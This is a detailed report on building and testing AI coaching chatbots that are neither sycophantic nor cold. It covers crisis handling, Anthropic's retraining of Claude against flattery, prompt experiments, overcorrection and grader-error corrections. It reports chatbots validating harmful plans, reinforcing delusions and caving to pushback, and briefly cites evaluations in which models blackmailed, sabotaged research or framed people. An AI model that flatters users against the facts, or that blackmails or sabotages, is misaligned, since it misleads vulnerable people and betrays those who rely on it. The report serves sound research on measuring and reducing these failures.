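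Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a person who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The favourite reply acknowledged the person and then gave crisis resources. Participants were divided over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Those with more signs of risk were less keen on crisis resources and handoffs. This is a reason to send more than a phone number, but not to withhold it. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional help showed no such link. The survey doesn't show whether the suggestion caused the contact.

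Mania is the easiest of the four to mistake for a coaching success. OpenAI's example is a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, believes they are getting closer to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply acknowledges the energy, points out the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and encourages rest and a conversation with a professional or someone close. The café user is also excited and wants to act fast. If they added that they hadn't slept since Tuesday and that the café would heal the city, the coach should stop discussing the budget and talk about sleep and getting help today.

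When a user expresses a delusion, the coach should neither agree nor try to win the argument. If a user believes that newscasters are targeting them, for example, the coach can respond to the fear, say that it has no evidence of this, and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. It should be especially wary of telling users that their ideas are momentous, which chatbots often did in logged conversations that turned delusional.

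The third rule doesn't work for a user with an eating disorder, because the goal itself may be part of the illness. In OpenAI's approved reply to a user who asks how to starve without others noticing, the assistant sympathises and says that this isn't healthy, but then offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". I think this offer is a mistake, particularly for a product built to help people reach targets, because the user wants to be thinner. A coach should drop the weight goal, stop tracking any calories or streaks, and encourage the user to see a doctor or an eating disorder service.

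Chatbots have a poor record in these situations. Just over half of Varadarajan's participants reported that a chatbot had at some point normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 reported this. Cross and colleagues conclude that current models don't safely manage strained conversations involving suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. A coach should therefore stop coaching on fairly modest evidence, even though it will sometimes stop for a user who was only tired or joking.

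Professional bodies are cautious, and the law is patchy. Varadarajan and colleagues note that the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in managing crises. Emerging competency frameworks for AI in health care leave responsibility for patients with the clinician, which doesn't help when no clinician is involved. Cross and colleagues argue that developers, services and regulators should share that responsibility. Illinois and Nevada prohibit using AI to provide therapy, so a company can't safely rely on a label such as "coach" if its product treats someone's depression. OpenAI's commitments for users under 18 include extra care around self-harm and encouragement to seek support offline. These commitments are company policy for OpenAI's models, so a coaching app that uses another model has to write its own.

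## Training and prompting a model to follow the rules

A developer such as Anthropic can train its model to follow the rules for a coach, while a company that uses another company's model has to rely mostly on instructions. Anthropic has described how often Claude flattered people who asked for personal advice, and how it then trained Claude to do so less.

### How often Claude flattered people who wanted guidance

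Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do, such as whether to take a job. About three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic focused on relationship guidance because it produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of them were sycophantic, so they account for about a third of all the sycophancy the classifier found. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

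Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't. Anthropic thinks it is harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral when users push back and give only one side of the story.

Frequent pushback can't explain much of the high rate for relationships, though, unless it has a far larger effect in those conversations. If pushback raised the rate from 9% to 18% everywhere, six percentage points more pushback would add only about half a point to it. The one-sided accounts are the most likely cause of the rest of the gap. Part of the doubling may also come from the classifier, because one of the signs it checked was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if the user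 challenges it.

### How Anthropic retrained Claude

The researchers first identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then used these patterns to create synthetic conversations about relationships. For example, a user might complain that their partner forgot their birthday, reject the suggestion that they ask why, and then list ten earlier slights.

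Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. These grades served as the reward signal. For the birthday complaint, one reply might conclude that the partner clearly doesn't care, while the other might acknowledge that the list sounds painful but say that it doesn't show why the partner forgot. The grader should prefer the second reply because it is more careful.

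Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so prefilling makes it harder to change course. For example, a model that has already agreed twice that a user's partner is selfish has to contradict itself to give an honest third reply.

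In this stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship guidance about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also improved across the other kinds of guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, kept changing its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

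Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios, so it can't say how much of the improvement they caused. The rate halved in conversations chosen because they had gone wrong, which doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. Claude models did the grading in both the training and the study, and people checked only a small subset of the results. If the graders all fail to recognize some kind of flattery, both the training and the study could miss it.

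A company that can't train a model could still copy the stress test. With users' permission, it could save the conversations in which its coach gave in and replay them whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

### Whether the training carries over

Anthropic's training scenarios were all about relationships, yet the new models also improved in other areas. If the relationship training caused that wider improvement, it would help developers of AI coaches, who can't write a training example for every plan that users will bring. But the new models also differed from the old ones in many other ways, so the study is weak evidence that it did.

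Experiments on other kinds of bad behaviour suggest that how well training works depends on what the examples teach. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples that also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

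Training on a much larger set of such examples lowered the rate to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, so the good test score was misleading. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own produced a similar test score with one twenty-eighth as much text, and that model also did best in the audits. Blackmail is very different from telling someone that their café plan is brave, but the training that worked was a form of personal advice, which is also what coaching products give.

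Anthropic's study has no comparison model, but OpenAI researchers used one to test transfer directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The first received only standard training data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

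In another version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. This is much better evidence of transfer than a comparison between two generations of Claude. But the evaluations mostly covered things like deception and cheating on tasks, so they don't show how a model would respond to someone complaining about a partner.

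Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The near-copies in the blackmail experiments are a good example of this, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Training can carry over to other contexts, but a developer can't assume that it has.

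The same examples can teach a model different lessons. A model trained on examples of a coach declining to blame an absent partner might learn not to judge people it hasn't heard from, or it might equally learn to avoid taking a position on anything. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different rules.

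A developer should vary the situations in its training examples and include the reason for each reply. It should also test the model on problems unlike those examples. If the examples are all about quarrels between couples, the test should include a business plan, a health scare and a fight with a landlord.

### Options for a company that rents its model

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two example prompts against sycophancy. The milder one tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to point out problems gently. The more assertive one includes "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." Neither mentions the user's feelings, and other research suggests this omission matters.

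*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 500 invented situations. Another model played the user, sending five messages and adapting the pressure to each reply. A judge model then checked the conversations for sycophancy and for what are called "cold" failures here: failing to acknowledge what the user had shared, misrepresenting it, or overriding the user's choices. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

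The researchers compared a baseline prompt with one that told the model to prioritise accuracy. For four models, they also tried a balanced prompt, which kept the instructions about holding a position but also asked the model to be proportionately warm and acknowledge what the user had disclosed. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

| Model and kind of failure | Baseline prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
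|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made all eight colder, five of them significantly so. The balanced prompt prevented nearly all of the coldness and still cut sycophancy by about half or more. When an accuracy prompt explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models tested with it still became colder. A prompt should probably tell the coach to acknowledge what the user has said, not just allow it to be kind.

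These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, and counted a conversation as a failure even if only one clause was at fault. They also wrote the balanced prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may do less well elsewhere.

For a coach, a short prompt based on the seven rules might include these instructions:

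> "If the user expresses a feeling, acknowledge it briefly, even when you disagree with them. Don't treat their account of another person's motives as fact. If they are about to do something that is hard to undo and the facts they've given point against it, say so plainly and give the reason. If they object without offering a new fact, argument or goal, keep your view but don't repeat all your reasoning. If you find no serious problem with the plan, say that."

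Nobody has tested this wording, but a company could compare it with its existing prompt in an afternoon.

A company can also put example dialogues in the prompt. An example can show how brief an acknowledgement should be, which is hard to specify in a rule. But the model may copy the example's surface details and warn every user about savings. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest adding the reason for each reply, although they used the examples for training, not in a prompt. It would also make sense to pair examples, such as the café user with four months of savings and the one with two years, to show the model when to challenge a user and when not to.

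The company could instead have a second model review each draft before the user sees it. The closest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who had Claude rewrite the advice in their training examples to fit its constitution better. A model trained without this rewriting behaved badly in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for a model trained with it. Rewriting can improve advice, but the researchers used it to prepare training data, not to correct live replies. Reviewing every draft in a product would also make replies slower and more expensive.

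A reviewing model can also make replies worse by deleting sympathy along with agreement, as the second step in the impartial chatbot from the three-week study probably did. It should therefore check for missing acknowledgement as well as unwarranted praise. Requiring a model to choose a therapeutic move before replying worked better than describing the moves in its prompt, so a reviewing model may also be more reliable if it has to answer specific questions, such as which words in the user's message justify the praise.

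A company that builds on a model whose weights anyone can download can also train that model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise short training runs against ten known problems, including sycophancy. Each run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to larger models. A small company could therefore do this kind of training, provided it can measure the behaviour it wants.

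A balanced prompt and a few paired examples would be a sensible starting point for most companies, because both are cheap and easy to undo. A reviewer is worth the extra cost where mistakes are serious, for example when a user is about to resign or end a relationship.

### How long prompted challenge lasts

An instruction to challenge users may work in the first reply and fail later. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, 94% of the sycophantic failures the judge cited with the baseline prompt came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them. If failures had been spread evenly across the five replies in each conversation, 80% would have come after the first. The simulated users also applied more pressure as the conversation went on.

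With the accuracy prompt, the share of conversations in which a model gave in to pressure without a good reason over five replies fell from 33% to 5%, averaged across the eight models. A prompt can therefore keep a model challenging the user through a short argument, but the conversations were too short to show whether the effect would last through an evening of chatting.

Longer tests give reason to doubt that an instruction to challenge the user will last. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user argued with a model for up to 25 turns, adding a new argument or detail each time. In one set of questions built on false premises, the model had given way on about half by turn 5 and on more than 90% by turn 25. The test measured how long the model held a position under constant argument, not how long it followed an instruction to challenge the user. Few coaching users would argue for 25 turns without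 a break, but a user may well raise the same complaint about a partner 25 times in a month.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 objections to a model's answers, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. More aggressive objections made the model more likely to agree with the user. An AI coach could therefore be least reliable with its angriest users, who may also be the most likely to act on what it says.

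People who write their own instructions report similar problems. Many of the chatbot users interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues had told their chatbots not to "glaze" them, a slang word for flattery. Some said they had to keep redirecting the chatbot, which one called "pulling the leash on it". Vecchione and colleagues argue that a chatbot still defaults to validation if it challenges people only when told to and then drifts back. They add that users find it hardest to keep correcting the chatbot when they are distressed. The interviews record users' impressions and don't measure how quickly an instruction stops working, but they give companies a good reason not to leave the correcting to users.

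Repeating the instructions late in a conversation might help. Having a second model review each draft might also help, because it would be given the rules afresh each time and would have no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. Both ideas are easy to test by replaying long conversations with and without each change.

### When a model overcorrects

Training against flattery can also go too far. If every training scenario contains a user who is wrong and objects to the truth, the reply that disagrees always gets the higher grade, and the model has no reason to learn to tell a bad plan from a good one. Scenarios built only from conversations in which a model gave in would have this flaw. To avoid it, a developer has to include users whose plans are sound and users who push back with a new fact that should change the answer.

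A model can become cold in a similar way. If the grader penalises unwarranted agreement but gives no credit for acknowledging a feeling, the model can drop the acknowledgement without lowering its score. Dropping it may even raise the score if the grader misclassifies sympathy as agreement.

In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, coldness was a much bigger problem than stubbornness. With the accuracy prompt, the share of conversations in which a model failed to acknowledge what the user had shared rose from 5% to 20%, and the share in which it misrepresented the user's account rose from 2% to 15%. About half of these cold failures were severe, while nearly all the sycophantic failures that remained were mild. The judge never found a model refusing to change its view when the user supplied good evidence. That is reassuring about prompts, but a model trained to resist pushback might still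 be stubborn.

Anthropic's halved sycophancy rate can't show whether Opus 4.7 overcorrected, because a colder or more contrary model would also have scored better. The reply about the clingy texts suggests the model didn't simply learn to disagree, but Anthropic picked that example. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against training a model on their judge's scores, since the model would learn to score well under the judge's interpretation of the rules. A company that does this needs a different judge, preferably a human one, to check whether the replies have improved.

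Overcorrection would be easiest to see with users who don't need correcting. The coach should tell the well-prepared café user that the plan looks sound. If it always finds "just one concern", it has probably learned to object regardless of the plan's merits. It has also become cold if it answers "I'm scared I'll let my partner down" with a list of start-up costs.

A company can also test a coach with two conversations that describe the same job, savings and café, but in one the user plans to resign and in the other to stay. If the coach argues against both plans, it is responding to the user's position rather than the facts.

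## Measuring whether replies are honest and supportive

If a company measures only how often its AI coach endorses bad plans, a coach that argues against every plan gets a perfect score. A useful test therefore also has to include users the coach should support, and count the mistakes it makes with them.

### Two error rates

Suppose a company has collected "challenge cases", in which informed judges agree that the coach should challenge the user, and "support cases", in which they agree it should support the user. The missed-challenge rate, M, is the share of challenge cases in which the coach endorses the plan. The unwarranted-challenge rate, U, is the share of support cases in which it challenges the user. The mean of M and U gives a single figure for comparing models. A coach that always agrees has an M of 100% and a U of 0%, and one that always disagrees has the reverse. Both have a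 mean of 50%, the same as would be expected from tossing a coin.

The table shows two invented models, each tested on 200 cases of each kind.

| | Missed challenges | M | Unwarranted challenges | U | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 200 | 30% | 10 of 200 | 5% | 17.5% |
| Model B | 10 of 200 | 5% | 80 of 200 | 40% | 22.5% |

Model B does worse on the mean. It misses a sixth as many challenges, so anyone who looked only at M would choose it, but it also challenges two in five of the users it should support.

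These percentages are less exact than they look. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is centred at (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) and extends z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) to either side. With p = 0.30, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, model A's true M could be from about 24% to 37%. The 5-point gap between the two means is even less certain, with an interval from roughly 0 to 10 points. So 400 cases are more than enough to show that these models fail in opposite ways, but barely enough to show which is better overall.

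The mean also treats both errors as equally bad. If a missed challenge does more than 1.4 times as much harm as an unwarranted one, model B is better. How often users need challenging matters too. If only one user in ten needs it, model A makes a mistake with 7.5% of users and model B with 36.5%. A company should therefore report M and U separately and use the mean only as a rough summary.

A few researchers already measure both whether assistants resist wrong suggestions and whether they accept correct ones. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, did this for seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions. Models that were willing to change their answers couldn't necessarily tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that prompts that reduced sycophancy also made models less willing to adopt a position from a source described as reliable.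 The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models), so a prompt that lowers M may well raise U.

### Cases and verdicts

It helps to write test cases in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as the café user with four months of savings and the one with two years. A coach that responds to every café plan with caution will fail one of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label whether each user claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so their grader can separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. A coaching test could use similar labels and also record the fact that decides each case.

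Judges should give their verdicts before they see any AI reply, because a fluent reply may sway them. They should also know the subject. A psychologist can judge a reply about a quarrel, but someone who has run a small business can better judge whether the café plan is sound. Judges also need a third option, "either would be fine", because that is true of many real plans.

Even experts may disagree about the quality of a reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies about mental health on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The disagreement was systematic, with each psychiatrist consistently applying their own coherent view of good care. An average of their ratings would therefore describe a view that none of them held.

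Clinicians agreed with one another much more in *VERA-MH* (2026), the suicide-risk benchmark that Purpose has used, scoring 0.77 on a different but comparable scale. The benchmark's designers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence. Clinicians also share more established practice on suicide risk than on, say, whether to leave a job. The narrow questions are still worth copying, because judges are more likely to agree on "Did the reply advise against resigning next week?" than on "Was the reply appropriately supportive?"

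Raw agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. If two raters each label 90% of replies harmful at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and an AI grader agreed on whether a counsellor's conduct was harmful in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

A company might sensibly try to avoid the problem by keeping only the cases its judges all agree on, but three judges tossing coins would also all agree on a quarter of the cases. The company should calculate kappa on the whole collection before removing any cases, and keep the disputed ones in a separate group. They can't count towards M or U, but they show how the coach behaves when reasonable people disagree.

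Judgments about a reply also depend on timing. One clinician interviewed by Lee and colleagues stressed the need to introduce challenge later in the interaction, so a reply that looks too agreeable on its own may be part of a good conversation. For the café user, the coach might need to raise the savings before the user gives notice, but not necessarily in its first sentence.

### Adding pushback

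Most sycophantic failures in longer tests come after the first reply, so each test case needs several turns. A company can write the user's messages in advance, which makes runs comparable, or have a second model play the user. Pulipaka and colleagues combined the two by giving their simulated user a plan and fixed facts without scripting its wording.

A model may give a different answer simply because someone has asked again, even without any pressure to change it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) put the same Reddit quarrels to four chatbots three times each. An AI grader gave all three replies the same label in only 76% of comparisons.

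*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of pushback from changes a model would make anyway. The researchers replay the model's own first answer word for word, add one line of pushback and ask for the answer again. The pushback ranges from a mildly expressed opposing opinion to an insult. The control condition omits only that line. If an AI coach dropped its advice in 30% of conversations with pushback and 12% without, only the 18-point difference would be evidence that it gives in to pressure.

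Tests should include some pushback that gives the coach a good reason to change its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 55 conversations in which the user produced valid new evidence, then scored them with the method from SYCON Bench, an older test that treats any change of side as a failure. That method recorded 25 failures, but the researchers' own grader found nothing wrong in 14 of them. In a coaching test about leaving a job to open a café, half the users might respond to a warning by saying that everyone who achieved anything was told to wait, and the other half by saying that their employer will keep the job open for six months. If the coach drops its warning because of the slogan, that would count as a missed challenge. Repeating the warning unchanged to a user whose job is being held would count as an unwarranted one.

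### The same conflict from each side

One kind of test doesn't need an expert to decide which answer is right. Suppose the café user asks whether their partner is being unfair. In a separate conversation, the partner describes the same facts and asks, "Am I being unfair?" If the coach sides with each of them, telling the user "yes" and the partner "no", at least one of the answers must be wrong.

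A coach that sides against both narrators also contradicts itself, this time by being contrary. Counting both kinds of contradiction gives a rough version of M and U without any judges. The count misses errors from a coach that consistently favours the person in the wrong, because that coach never contradicts itself.

The two accounts must contain the same facts, and the question must have one correct answer. "Who is to blame?" is a poor question if both people behaved reasonably, because a coach could truthfully reassure each of them.

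### The ELEPHANT benchmark

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this type. It shares several authors with the Science paper about endorsement in quarrels. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. The table shows how common three of the benchmark's four kinds of social sycophancy were in replies to 3,027 requests for advice, averaged over 11 models and compared with replies written by people.

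| Kind of social sycophancy | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them | 88% | 60% |

The models also exceeded people by an average of 46 percentage points on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers had been blamed by readers. These requests and quarrels appear to be the same ones used in the Science paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. When given another 3,777 statements that contained an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models left it unchallenged 86% of the time.

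The fourth kind, moral sycophancy, means siding with both people in a conflict when each tells their side. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged that the writer wasn't in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong. On average, they told both narrators they weren't in the wrong in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B.

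This is the most convincing of the four measures because it doesn't depend on Reddit users' opinions of good manners or on an AI grader. But it counts only pairs in which a model cleared both narrators, so a model that blamed everyone would score zero. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student-style project, Wang also found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out what the wrongdoer did, clearing both narrators may be reasonable. Using only faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial. A company that writes its own pairs should have a person check that both accounts include every awkward fact.

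### Newer scores

Klem and Peters ran the benchmark on newer models in spring 2026. They tested each model through its API, the connection developers use, and through the consumer app, where the company adds its own instructions and features. The table shows how often the models cleared both narrators in 1,000 pairs, and how often an AI grader decided they had accepted the framing of a user whom Reddit readers had blamed.

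| Model | Cleared both, API | Cleared both, app | Accepted framing, API | Accepted framing, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

When tested through the API, the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models cleared both narrators of wrongdoing about as often as those companies' models had in the original study, so there is little sign of progress on this measure. These figures may not apply to the stronger models that all three companies have released since then.

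The same model could look twice as sycophantic in the app as through the API or, in DeepSeek's case, half as sycophantic. Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the apps caused the differences. A company that builds a coach on one of these models has to test the finished product, because neither column predicts how the model will behave once the company adds its own prompt and perhaps a memory of the user.

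Model rankings don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. Of the models tested in both SycEval and ELEPHANT, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. SycEval tests whether models abandon factual answers under pressure, and a model that sticks to its arithmetic answers may still take the user's side in a conflict with a partner.

### Tests made for therapy

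Some tests come closer to what a coach does. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) adapts ELEPHANT's method to mental health, using life advice, family conflicts and statements about self-destructive or irresponsible behaviour. One measure is how often a model rejects the problematic actions. A model that rejected everything would score very well on this measure, so the test also needs a matching set of sensible actions.

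*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models counsel 100 simulated clients for 40 to 50 turns each. The clients followed scripts that tested particular skills at set points. To test memory, a client might ask whether the counsellor remembered a conflict with a brother. A grader then compared two models' sessions at a time rather than scoring each one, and its agreement with psychologists exceeded 0.7. The long scripted sessions would suit a coaching test well, but the 12 skills include empathy, suggestions and reframing, with no separate score for telling clients something they don't want to hear.

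*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) is about replies that sound empathetic but subtly validate a client's harmful thinking. Its benchmark has 1,000 cases each for peer support, counselling and crises. According to the paper, AI graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade, because they too respond to how supportive a reply sounds.

A coaching company can borrow methods from these tests, but if its users ask about jobs, money and arguments at home, it will still have to write most of its own test cases.

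### Correcting for an AI grader's mistakes

Few companies can have people read hundreds of conversations for every new version, so most will use a language model to grade them, as Anthropic did when it measured sycophancy in Claude. The choice of grader can greatly change the result. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval on 400 questions and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 answers as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but only 29 answers were flagged by both.

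Graders also make large mistakes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of VERA-MH, compared GPT-4o's ratings with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high where a clinician's rating was best practice.

If a company knows how often its grader errs, it can correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. The grader's flags consist of the sycophantic replies it catches and the acceptable ones it flags by mistake:

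observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the rate an AI grader reports for the grader's own errors, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose a grader flags 10% of replies as sycophantic, with a sensitivity of 0.80 (it catches 80% of sycophantic replies) and a specificity of 0.95 (it correctly passes 95% of the rest). The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 replies, about 67 would be sycophantic. The grader would catch about 53 of those and wrongly flag about 47 others, so nearly half of its flags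 would be wrong.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's answers. The sample needs to be fairly large, particularly for specificity. If the grader correctly passes 190 of 200 acceptable replies, its specificity is probably between 0.91 and 0.97. With specificity in that range, the true rate in the example could be between 1.4% and 9.1%, even if the sensitivity of 0.80 were exact.

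*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the final figure. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.87) and specificity (0.97) on 164 pairs of remarks that people had labelled as similar or not. They then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing new random samples of the data and of the two accuracy figures, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

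The correction can't rescue a poor grader. Klem and Peters compared theirs with two human raters, and on the 83 replies where the humans agreed about framing, the humans found a problem in 30% and the grader in 52%. Their published figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of about 0.59. Applied to the 93% for ChatGPT in the app, the formula gives a "true" rate of 148%. The validation sample was small and deliberately included a spread of grader scores, so it may not represent ChatGPT's replies. But the impossible answer shows why the framing columns deserve much less trust than those for clearing both narrators. (The original ELEPHANT study reported good agreement between the same grader model and its own raters.)

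*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the correction formula divides by a very small number, so small errors become huge. It also explains that reusing the same figures for several models assumes the grader errs equally often on each, which is doubtful for coaches. Suppose a blunt model and a warm model are each sycophantic in 20% of replies, and the grader catches 90% of the blunt model's failures but only 60% of the warm model's. With no false alarms, it would report rates of 18% and 12%, though the models are equally sycophantic. People should therefore label some replies from every model in the comparison, and estimate the grader's errors separately for challenge cases and support cases.

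### Scoring warmth separately

ELEPHANT's validation score rises when a reply acknowledges a feeling, whatever advice follows. "It makes sense that this hurts" would count as sycophantic even if the next sentence advised against resigning. Cheng and colleagues recognise that validation can be appropriate, but their score doesn't distinguish those cases.

Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write an honest and a flattering reply to each of 50 messages. Both replies had the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but the honest one ended with the conclusion the facts supported, while the flattering one endorsed the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged all 50 honest replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The researchers' own grader also flagged 48 of the flattering replies, but none of the honest ones.

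They then had Luna write 200 replies with no sympathy. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged only 2.5% of these, but 56.5% failed the researchers' test of whether a reply acknowledged and respected the person. One user had been helping a grieving family and had come across some affectionate emails. The reply included the line "Delete nothing, block nobody, investigate nothing" and didn't mention the death. The researchers designed both the replies and the competing test, so the comparison was likely to favour their grader. The result is still strong evidence that a company could improve its ELEPHANT scores by making its coach colder.

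A company should score warmth separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues do by counting failures for coldness on their own. Their grader checks whether the reply would still address this particular person without its sympathetic words, so a model can't pass by starting every message with "That sounds really hard." For sycophancy, the grader checks what would change if the most flattering sentence were deleted. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same, and serious if the user would come away with a different message.

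The warmth score shouldn't go into the mean of M and U, because a coach could then make up for missed warnings with kind words. Keeping it separate also shows which models avoid flattery by being cold. With an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate (26%) of the eight models in Pulipaka and colleagues' study, but also the highest rate of cold failures (26%). None of the other seven had a cold failure rate above 5.5%.

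### What a transcript leaves out

Whoever writes an invented case knows whether the partner in it was being negative. In a real conversation, the grader has only the user's account, as the coach did, so it can judge whether the coach went beyond the evidence but not whether the user left something out.

The coach's own omissions are easier to find, because a grader can count the considerations the coach raised for and against the plan, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

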